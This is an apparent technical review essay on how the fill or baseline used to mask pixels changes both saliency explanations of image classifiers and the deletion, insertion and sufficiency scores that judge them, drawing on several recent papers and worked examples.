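Two pixels are enough to show the reversal. Pixel A has a brightness of 0.2 and a weight of 3, and pixel B has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 1, so the output is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Plain gradients rank A first, since 3 is more than 1. Gradient-times-input ranks B first, since 0.9 is more than 0.6. Both orders begin and end at the same output, so only the output after the first removal matters, and lower is better:

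| Fill used by the score | A removed first | B removed first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.9 | 0.6 | gradient-times-input |
| Added noise, average −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | plain gradients |
| Added noise, average +0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | gradient-times-input |

The main point still holds after the correction, because the best ranking still changes with the masking value. But the proof adds noise to each pixel, while the paper's experiments replace the pixel with noise. For a linear classifier, replacing pixels with uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as painting them mid-grey, so the best ranking is by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5). The proof also doesn't cover the common saliency maps that use the size of the gradient without its sign, which would rank a pixel with a strongly negative weight near the top.

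### Eleven fills, more than fifteen methods

No such formula exists for deep networks, so *Back to the Baseline* tests the effect directly. It ranks over 15 explanation methods for a ResNet50 by their deletion scores on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, once with each of eleven fills. The ranking changes considerably with the fill, but is much more stable when it is based on insertion scores.

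For a vision transformer, tested with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unreliable as before, and insertion was now slightly unstable too. The paper presents the rankings as plots, which show that methods change places but make it hard to judge how often the methods that swap were nearly equal.

A smaller experiment has more legible numbers. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored three methods on MNIST digits with a deletion curve, first replacing pixels with uniform noise and then blurring them. Lower is better:

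| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation went from last to first. This method passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. KernelSHAP is a variant of LIME that approximates Shapley values. Both fills are in common use, so a paper could report either column without raising suspicion.

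### Why insertion looks stable

*Back to the Baseline* argues that insertion's stability is not evidence that it is reliable. Insertion starts from an image made only of the fill, which is out of distribution for the network. Whatever the fill, the methods that do well are therefore the ones whose top pixels bring the image back towards the training data in the fewest steps. According to the paper, about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score comes from images close to the training data.

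The paper marks the steps in which each curve builds up 80% of its area, then checks how unusual the images in those steps are. It uses 80% for both scores, so the figure seems to be a cutoff chosen for the comparison, and the finding is where those steps lie. Whether an image counts as out of distribution is a matter of degree.

The contrast follows from the shape of the curves. In the four-quarter example, 87% of the deletion area comes from images with at most half of the photograph replaced, because confidence is already low once half is replaced. For insertion, 38% of the area comes from images with at least half replaced, about three times the share for deletion. That 38% would rise to 80% only if many images with less than half of their pixels masked also counted as out of distribution. This is plausible for scattered masks, since Jain and colleagues found that blacking out a quarter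 of the image in small squares produced largely unrelated predictions.

If the account is right, insertion may partly measure how compact a map is. One solid patch gives a convolutional network edges and textures to work with, while the same number of scattered pixels gives it almost nothing. The results of Chockler and colleagues for ResNet50 on ImageNet fit this. The last column subtracts deletion from insertion, and would be about 0 for a random ranking:

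| Tool | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.01 |

ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM highlight regions and score best on insertion. GradientSHAP and integrated gradients score individual pixels from the network's gradients, so their maps tend to be speckled, and they score best on deletion. Removing scattered pixels damages the whole photograph, which lowers the network's confidence whether or not those pixels were important.

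KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores in the table are almost identical, as they would be for a random ordering of the pixels, and the same was true on two other networks. Yet its deletion score is better than those of ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM. A method can evidently score well on deletion without identifying the pixels that matter to the classifier.

### Several explanations in one photograph

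Chockler and colleagues raise a separate objection, that a low deletion score reflects the model and the type of image, not the quality of the explanation. They compare the starfish photograph, from which ReX extracts four explanations, with a bison photograph that has a single point of interest. The starfish has a good insertion score of 0.97 but a mediocre deletion score of 0.32, while the bison's deletion score is 0.1. They argue that the starfish map isn't worse, and that confidence stays high because three explanations still produce the class after one is removed.

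A small example shows the conflict with insertion. Suppose a photograph has four parts, and the classifier's confidence is 0.9 if parts 1 and 2 are both visible or parts 3 and 4 are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. There are then two minimal explanations, {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

- Ranking the parts 1, 2, 3, 4 gives an insertion score of 0.60 and a deletion score of 0.60.
- Ranking them 1, 3, 2, 4 gives 0.40 for both.

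The first ranking completes one explanation before starting the next, so it has the better insertion score, while the second breaks both explanations as early as possible and has the better deletion score. No ranking is best on both scores, and someone looking for a minimal explanation would want the first ranking.

ReX doesn't have the best deletion scores, so its developers have an interest in this argument, but the example holds for any tool. Their conclusion goes too far when several tools explain the same photograph and network. The number of minimal explanations is then the same for every tool, so differences in deletion scores must come from the maps and how they interact with the masking value. The argument is strongest against comparing deletion scores between photographs, networks or masking values. The number of minimal explanations depends on the masking value, so changing that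 value can raise or lower every method's deletion score even if the maps stay the same.

### Symmetric relevance gain

The difference between insertion and deletion is also a proposed remedy. Blücher and colleagues call it the symmetric relevance gain. If R is the area under the curve for a random ranking, a method's gain over chance is R − deletion on one side and insertion − R on the other. Adding the two cancels R:

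(R − deletion) + (insertion − R) = insertion − deletion

R depends heavily on the fill, so cancelling it should help. With a mild fill, R might be 0.5, and a method might score 0.3 on deletion and 0.7 on insertion, a gain of 0.2 on each. With a harsh fill, R might be 0.2, and the same method might score 0.1 on deletion and 0.5 on insertion, for gains of 0.1 and 0.3. The total gain is 0.4 in both cases.

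The test covered 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four numbers of segments and two versions of ResNet50. Deletion produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and insertion produced 23. In one case, with patches from training photographs as the fill, integrated gradients came first of three methods on deletion and last on insertion. With a diffusion model's fills, it came last on deletion and first on insertion. The symmetric relevance gain produced only 7 rankings, which differed only among neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The variance of the score for layer-wise relevance propagation was 0.011 on deletion, 0.013 on insertion and 0.0005 on the symmetric relevance gain.

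*Back to the Baseline* repeated the test with ten fills, twelve methods and 14,000 explanations, and found the combined score as unstable as the deletion and insertion scores on their own. It attributes the difference from the earlier result to the fills, since the five used in the earlier test remove relatively little information. The number of methods may also matter, because with twelve methods, more pairs have scores so close that a small change can reverse their order.

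In the linear classifier with a zero fill, keeping only pixel B gives 0.9 and removing it gives 0.6, so ranking B first gives the higher combined score. With added noise that averages −0.5, keeping only A gives 1.0 and removing it gives 0.0, so ranking A first scores higher. The preferred order reverses, as it does for deletion alone, because subtraction cancels the part of the fill's effect that is common to all rankings but not the fill's interaction with the values of particular pixels. The fall from 17 and 23 rankings to 7 suggests that the symmetric relevance gain improves on either score alone, but the choice of fill can still change which ranking scores higher.

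Researchers may feel justified in judging explanations with a single masking value. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) used one to compare more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs. With the largest number of random masks, LIME, SHAP, RISE and a fourth way of calculating the scores all averaged between 24.0% and 25.8%, so the calculation hardly mattered. The way the image was divided mattered much more. Every combination masked with the ImageNet mean to produce its explanations, and the scoring masked with each photograph's own mean, a similar grey. This can't have favoured one calculation over another, but the results might be different with black.

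Blücher and colleagues also consider deletion trustworthy on its own if a diffusion model supplies the fill, though this requires a lot of computation. *Back to the Baseline* gives a counterexample in which one method selected scattered pixels and another selected a more coherent area. The diffusion model painted much the same content back in both cases, so the two methods got the same deletion score. A fill that restores the image this well can hide the difference the score is supposed to measure.

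### Averaging the ranks over many settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues examined how a researcher could exploit the choice of settings. They searched for the combination that most favoured a given method, choosing from three fills (two kinds of noise and a blur), three step sizes and two ways of scaling the maps, all common in the literature. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of their three methods come first. On ImageNet they could narrow the gaps between the methods, but the same one always came first.

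Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it much harder to choose settings that favor a particular method, but the average still depends on which settings are included. Two of the three fills here are noise, so noise accounts for two thirds of the average. An average can also hide large differences between individual rankings. On ImageNet, saliency ranked first with the default settings and in all three attempts at manipulation, yet it had the worst average rank of the three methods. Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore recommend also publishing the ranking for each dataset, and they acknowledge that a badly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier.

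### Retraining after removal

An older remedy changes the network instead of the score. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed replacing the top-ranked pixels in the training images with the fill and retraining the network. The new network has been trained on images containing the fill, so if its accuracy is still low, the missing information is probably the cause.

Retraining takes a lot of computation because every method needs a new network for each fraction of pixels removed. Fifteen methods and nine fractions would require 135 networks. Retraining also lets information leak through the shape of the removed pixels, a problem that *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analysed. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. The network's accuracy then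 stays high, so the test wrongly suggests that the map missed the bird.

Another approach needs less computation. It trains the network once on images with a single patch missing, then deletes one patch at a time in the test. The patches are the same for every photograph, so their shape reveals nothing about the image, and the network has already seen such images in training. The score measures how closely the drops in confidence match the map's ranking of the patches. But deleting one patch at a time can't detect redundant explanations, where each is enough to support the decision without the other. In the example with two minimal explanations, no single deletion changes the confidence, so all four parts would seem irrelevant. Both forms of retraining also test a different network from the one whose decision needed explaining.

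### Searching for the fill that scores best

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *BEE*, accept that each score suits different fills and search for the fill that suits the chosen score. BEE is short for Baseline Exploration-Exploitation. It makes maps in a similar way to integrated gradients, but starts from a baseline in the network's last convolutional or attention layer instead of a baseline image. Its training repeats four steps:

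1. Choose one of five types of baseline (constant, blur, uniform noise, noise centred on the original values, or values from a training image), favouring types that have done well on similar photographs.
2. Draw a baseline of that type and make a map with it.
3. Score the map with the chosen metric, such as deletion.
4. Raise or lower the estimated chance of success for that type.

After training on 5,000 photographs, BEE draws eight baselines for each new photograph, makes eight maps, and returns the one with the best score.

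With a ResNet101 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, BEE outperformed every other method tested on all eight metrics. Its deletion score was 11.2%, against 13.2% for the next best method, and its insertion score was 51.2%, against 48.1%. The best baseline depended on the metric. Uniform noise produced the best map in 51% of cases when judged by deletion, but in only 26% when judged by insertion. For noise centred on the original values, the figures were 19% and 41%.

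A high score from such a search shows that one of eight maps did well on the test that selected it. Even if the eight maps were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above the mean for normally distributed scores. The competing methods had one attempt each. The search also runs separately for each metric, so the deletion and insertion scores may come from different maps, and the eight winning results in the row may not all describe the same explanation.

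*BEE* reports that the trends stayed the same when the metrics used fills other than black. This would be expected if the search was rerun for each fill, since it would adapt to each one. A better test would be to choose the map with one fill and score it with another, or to choose it by its deletion score and report its insertion score.

### What a comparison of masking values has to report

A researcher who wants to know whether black, grey or a learned fill makes better explanations needs to report more than one score per fill:

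- **Both fills.** The fill that made the explanation and the fill in the score are separate choices, and each needs stating as the colour that the network received.
- **Every combination of the two.** The fairest evidence comes from the cases where they differ.
- **A random ranking under each scoring fill.** With harsh fills, Blücher and colleagues found that a random ranking beat established methods on both deletion and insertion.
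- **The network's output on the fill alone.** This gives the end of the deletion curve and the start of the insertion curve.
- **Both scores, with the size of the steps or segments.** In the 40 set-ups, the number of segments predicted changes in the deletion ranking as well as the fill did.
- **Any choice made with the help of the score.** If the score selected the fill or the map, a different score has to judge the result.
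- **The agreement between rankings as a number, and its uncertainty.** Otherwise a swap between two near-equal methods looks the same as a real reversal.

The Shapley-value comparison by Blücher and colleagues comes closest to this design, but its conclusion changes when we leave out the cases where the same fill both made and scored the explanation. Explanations made with patches from training photographs then scored best under all three other fills. Yet Blücher and colleagues had judged these patches unreliable because they steeply lowered the network's confidence.

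## Is dependence on the masking value a bias?

The masking value affects both explanations and the scores used to judge them. Whether this effect counts as a bias depends on the definition. The literature uses the word in at least three senses, and a masking value can be biased in one sense without being biased in the others.

### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning results tend to miss the true answer in the same direction. Schlegel and Hänsch use the word this way when they say constant baselines are prone to "unintended biases", because a region that matches the baseline can get a low score even if it is important. This assumes that the region has a true importance. Chanchal and colleagues make a similar assumption when they warn that a meaningful masking value can hide how the model behaves on the original image.

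Jain and colleagues use "missingness bias" to mean a shift of predictions towards certain classes, so measuring it doesn't require a true explanation for comparison.

People also speak of a researcher's bias when a result depends on a choice that the reader can't see. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) raise this problem for climate science in *Carefully choose the baseline*. Some explanation methods have a baseline built into the algorithm, often without the user knowing.

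Suppose a flood-mapping network treats dark areas as water, and a paper reports which areas keep the prediction when everything else is black. The black mask shifts predictions towards water, so it has missingness bias. But the paper states that the mask is black, and it correctly identifies the areas that keep the prediction under that mask.

### The argument that every explanation is biased

The general case against masking values has three premises and a conclusion:

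1. An explanation should depend only on the model and the image.
2. Minimal explanations change with the masking value.
3. No masking value is privileged over the others.
4. Every minimal explanation therefore partly reports the choice of the person who picked the value.

### Can an explanation do without a reference?

Mamalakis and colleagues argue that two people who explain the same classification by the same network must agree on a baseline before they can get the same answer. Even in a linear model, input i contributes wᵢxᵢ only if the baseline is zero. The need for a baseline therefore comes from the task of dividing an output among the inputs, however simple the model is.

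On this view, explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. A minimal explanation with masking value b answers the question "Which pixels are enough to turn a plain rectangle of colour b into an 'ibex'?" Each b gives a different question, so the four explanations of the three-pixel classifier, {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {3}, are correct answers to four different questions.

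Mamalakis and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that estimates the underlying global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. They trained it on 70 runs of a climate simulation and explained its output of 15.4°C for a simulated 2022. The explanation methods divide the difference between this output and the output for the baseline among the 10,512 points on the map. The researchers tried four baselines:

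| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

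The Himalayas help explain why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not why the Earth isn't at 0°C. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline, so the choice of baseline caused the differences between the maps. However, the network was small and nearly linear, and the two methods might agree less on a large image classifier.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, reached a similar conclusion using a system whose equations are known. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, and used the equations to calculate a separate reference answer for each family of explanation methods. They found that the families measure different things, so there is no single true explanation. An explanation can still be wrong about what its family measures.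 The network's explanations could be furthest from the references where its forecasts were best. This mismatch may come from the network, since it can forecast well without having learned the physics.

Mamalakis and colleagues doubt that classifiers need several baselines. They argue that the classes already provide the contrast, so one uninformative baseline, for which the classifier is equally confident in every class, should be enough. This is only partly convincing, because the classes determine which outcome the user compares with "ibex" but not what goes into the masked pixels. Equal confidence also doesn't single out one baseline, since the three-pixel classifier gives every plain image the same score.

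The contrastive view also works best when someone wants to know what distinguishes the input from the baseline. A climate scientist may well want to compare 2022 with 1850–1880. Few people want to compare a photograph of an ibex with a grey rectangle, and users rarely learn that the explanation makes this comparison. According to Mamalakis and colleagues, geoscience papers typically don't discuss the baseline. A reader who sees a patch of ground labelled as the explanation for "ibex" will naturally take it as the reason the classifier gave the whole photograph that label.

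Reporting the masking value as a number may not be enough to identify which question an explanation answers. Kelly and Chockler compare two networks that are identical except that one receives inputs shifted by a constant, which its first layer subtracts. They show that both networks have the same minimal explanations if the masking value shifts by the same constant. Suppose a copy of the three-pixel classifier receives every pixel with 0.5 added and subtracts the 0.5 internally, so that it classifies every photograph as the original does. A mask of 0 in the copy is equivalent to a mask of −0.5 in the original. It gives two minimal explanations, {1} and {2}, whereas a mask of 0 in the original gives only {1}, so papers on the two networks would report the same masking value but different explanations.

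### How much changes, and whether some values are better

Explanations do change with the masking value, but not completely. On ImageNet, ReX's explanations under different constant masking values overlapped by roughly half to two thirds. Schlegel and Hänsch argue that an explanation is more credible when different fills agree on it, and that disagreement calls for caution. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that explanations can agree and all be wrong.

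The pixels that several explanations share may not form an explanation themselves. In the three-pixel classifier, pixel 1 belongs to the explanations for all three masking values (zero, the minimum and the mean), but it isn't sufficient alone when the masking value is the mean.

The premise that no value is privileged is harder to defend. Some fills do measurably better than others, and the clearest evidence comes from text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They compared five ways of doing so:

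- blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens
- replacing them with the special mask token that these models meet in their initial training
- cutting them out, which shortens the text
- replacing their internal vectors with zeros
- averaging the output over plausible replacement words from a language model

Accuracy fell least with blocked attention and the mask token. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zeros than with the mask token. Accuracy with plausible words was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method, even though they produce the most natural text. But plausible words can change a sentence's meaning, so this loss doesn't prove that the inputs were unfamiliar to the model.

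Hase and colleagues then trained new BERT models on a mixture of complete and masked texts. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the replacement methods, while accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. Training can therefore make a fill privileged. An image classifier trained only on complete photographs has no equivalent of the mask token, and Chanchal and colleagues found no constant that was consistently best across networks and datasets.

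However, the argument holds even if some values are better than others, as long as two reasonable values give different explanations, which is common. The conclusion is then weaker. Part of a minimal explanation reflects the choice of value, and the size of that part depends on the network. This is a reason to report the value used, but the explanation isn't an error, because each value has its own correct answer.

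### The out-of-distribution objection

Even with the masking value declared, the network may never have been trained on anything like the masked images. Hooker and colleagues raised an older form of this objection when they argued that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because the mask removed information or because the input was unusual. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They argue that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, because replacing the features changed the output. Asking what would have happened if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

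Hase and colleagues object that explanations based on inputs unlike the training data don't convey what users expect. Users take an explanation to show what a model has learned to treat as evidence, but on such inputs the model's output depends heavily on factors unrelated to learning from data, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. Hase and colleagues call this mismatch social misalignment, a term they take from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg.

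Suppose two models learn to classify single words as positive or negative, and both give "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive. To explain this prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in the training data for this task. One model happens to give the token 0.5 and the other 0.8. The importance of "good", measured as the drop in probability, is then 0.4 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

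Hase and colleagues also searched for small sets of tokens that preserve a model's confidence. On SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the best sets from a random search left an ordinary BERT about 1.5 points more confident than the complete text did. For models trained on masked texts, the best sets left confidence about 15 points lower. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets that push confidence to an extreme. If this also holds for images, some minimal explanations are small because the masked image is unlike the network's training data. But the comparison is between different models, and on the other datasets this measure did not change much.

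### When "it's a valid image" is a good reply

Chockler and colleagues call a partly covered photograph a "perfectly valid image". They say this to defend a different point, that covering some pixels doesn't change the others, but it also works as a reply to the objection. Objects block each other in real photographs, and a classifier has to output something for any image it receives. Chockler and colleagues add that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses, even if people find it unintuitive. If a network outputs "ibex" for a patch of ground on grey, that is a fact about the network, and so is any effect of its random initial weights.

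The reply works when the question is how the network classifies altered images. An engineer whose camera is often partly blocked, for example, needs to know how the network classifies partly covered images. Someone checking a network's security needs to know whether it might classify a few pixels of gravel on a grey background as an animal, since an attacker can submit any image.

It works less well for the heavily masked images in a typical search. The covered photographs Chockler and colleagues had in mind were ImageNet pictures with a patch added where it didn't change the classification, whereas ReX's extraction step often covers more than 95% of the image.

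The reply fails if we want to know why the network classified the complete photograph as it did. With a black mask, {1} is the only minimal explanation in the three-pixel classifier. Yet masking only pixel 2 lowers the score from 2.4 to 1.4 and changes the class. Pixel 2 is needed in the complete image because pixel 3 counts against class A. The explanation leaves out pixel 2 because the black mask also hides pixel 3. It is therefore a poor account of the original classification, even though pixel 1 on black does give class A.

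Kelly and Chockler consider a stricter condition that prevents this: the explanation must keep the class no matter which other pixels are restored. Such an explanation must share at least one pixel with every set whose masking changes the class. Otherwise, masking that set would leave the whole explanation visible, and the class would have to both change and stay the same. In the three-pixel classifier, the stricter condition changes the explanation for black from {1} to {1, 2}, which matches the explanation for the image minimum. The explanations for the mean and maximum remain {1, 3} and {3}, so the explanation still depends on the masking value.

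A simple check for the ibex would be to mask the ground that the search returned and leave the rest of the photograph visible. If the network still outputs "ibex", that ground was sufficient for that output on the masked background but unnecessary in the photograph.

### Sufficiency without a single masking value

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three definitions of sufficiency, two of which don't rely on one fixed fill. Let x(S, z) be the image that takes the pixels in S from the photograph x and all other pixels from a second image z. Then S is sufficient in the:

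- baseline sense if N(x(S, z)) = N(x) for one fixed z
- probabilistic sense if N(x(S, z)) = N(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, when z comes from a distribution D that keeps the pixels in S fixed
- robust sense if N(x(S, z)) = N(x) for every z within a distance ε of x

The usual definition of a minimal explanation is the baseline version, in which z is a plain rectangle of colour b. The robustness β that Chanchal and colleagues measured is the probability in the probabilistic version, which they estimated from 100 backgrounds.

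The three-pixel classifier has pixels (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), weights (2, 2, −4) and a cutoff of 1.7. For the probabilistic version, let each masked pixel take an independent random value, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only pixel 2 is masked, the score is 1.4 + 2z₂, which exceeds 1.7 when z₂ is above 0.15. The set {1, 3} therefore keeps the class with probability 0.85. For the robust version, let each masked pixel move by up to ε. If only pixel 3 is kept and ε is 0.12, the score can fall from 2.4 to 2.4 − 0.24 − 0.24 = 1.92 at worst, so {3} is sufficient. The same calculations for the other sets give these minimal explanations:

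| Requirement | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| Baseline, z = 0 | {1} |
| Baseline, z = 0.5 | {1, 3} |
| Probability at least 0.4 | {3} |
| Probability at least 0.8 | {1, 3} |
| Probability at least 0.9 | {1, 2, 3} |
| Every value within 0.05 of the original | the empty set |
| Every value within 0.12 of the original | {3} and {1, 2} |
| Every value from 0 to 1 | {1, 2, 3} |

The probabilistic and robust versions remove the single masking value, but the user must choose D and δ, or ε, and these choices also change the explanation.

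Robust sufficiency guarantees baseline sufficiency only if the range of allowed changes includes the baseline. Pixel 3 is sufficient for every change of up to 0.12 in the other two pixels. Black is further than that from their values, and replacing them with black gives a score of −0.4 and class B.

### What the stronger definitions cost

An explanation that works for every fill in a collection must contain a minimal explanation for each one, so it is at least as large as the smallest explanation for each fill. (Kelly and Chockler's lemma states this inclusion backwards.) In the three-pixel classifier, an explanation that works for all four usual masking values needs all three pixels. An explanation that must work for every possible fill may need the whole photograph.

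Using MNIST digits, Bassan and colleagues showed how much the definitions can differ. They ran three existing tools on an ordinary network and tested the resulting sets under each definition. The robust test allowed changes of up to 0.12, the probabilistic test used uniform random values, and the baseline test used zero, the colour of the empty background.

| Tool | Share of image kept | Passed robust | Passed probabilistic | Passed baseline |
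|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.10% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |

Gradient search kept 40% of each image, but setting the remaining pixels to zero still changed the predicted class about five times out of six. Zeros erase any strokes outside the kept set, whereas changes of 0.12 leave them almost intact. A reader who knew only that 98% of the sets were "sufficient" could not tell that masking with zeros usually changes the class.

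Bassan and colleagues also trained networks that output a sufficient set along with each prediction. On MNIST, the sets averaged 1.42% of the image for the robust version, 0.65% for the probabilistic version and 23.69% for the baseline version. They suggest that a fixed baseline pushes the network more strongly towards unfamiliar inputs. On text, the probabilistic sets were larger, at 49.7% of a film review compared with 29.0% for the baseline version. Each figure comes from a differently trained network, so the results don't show how the definitions would affect set size on the same network. A set of 0.65% is only about five pixels of an MNIST image. Because the network learns to choose the pixels and classify the masked image at the same time, its choice of pixels might encode the class.

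On ImageNet, the existing tools took an average of about 2 to 4.5 minutes per image, while the trained network took about a ten-thousandth of a second. But its accuracy fell by 4.7 points, and about 19% of its sets failed the robust test. This approach also requires retraining, so it cannot explain a network that is already in use.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard under all three definitions. Bassan and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for a fixed baseline, Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the robust version and NP^PP-hard for the probabilistic version. Researchers generally believe that problems of the last two kinds are much harder. With a fixed baseline, checking a candidate set takes one run of the network. The robust version requires checking that no fill in the range changes the class, and the probabilistic version requires determining how many fills keep it. Unless P = NP, no fast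 method for the baseline or probabilistic version can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest than the whole image is. These are worst-case results, and practical tools can still find small sets on ordinary photographs.

Adding pixels to a robustly sufficient set keeps it robustly sufficient, because there are then fewer fills to consider. We can therefore check that such a set is minimal by trying to remove each pixel separately, which is not enough with a fixed baseline.

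### Choosing the backgrounds openly

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) makes the choice of backgrounds part of the definition by defining an explanation relative to a set K of contexts. For an image classifier, these are the images that the user considers possible. The explanation must produce the class in every context in K, and no smaller part of it may do so. A partial explanation needs to produce the class only with probability β, and the full definition also sets a probability α that the pixels are part of an actual cause of the output. Under this definition, an explanation always depends on K as well as on the model and the image, and a user who states K has declared the choice of backgrounds.

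Allowing every possible image doesn't make K neutral. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a classifier that looks for brain tumours in scans of the general population. Suppose 99.5% of these scans get the output "no tumour". If β has to be at least 0.99, the empty set is sufficient, because a random scan almost always gets that output. Chockler and Halpern propose using scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring a β very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

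They also suggest limiting K to scans in which every unsuspicious region is white "or some other neutral color". This brings back a constant masking value, so one must again check that the network treats that color as neutral.
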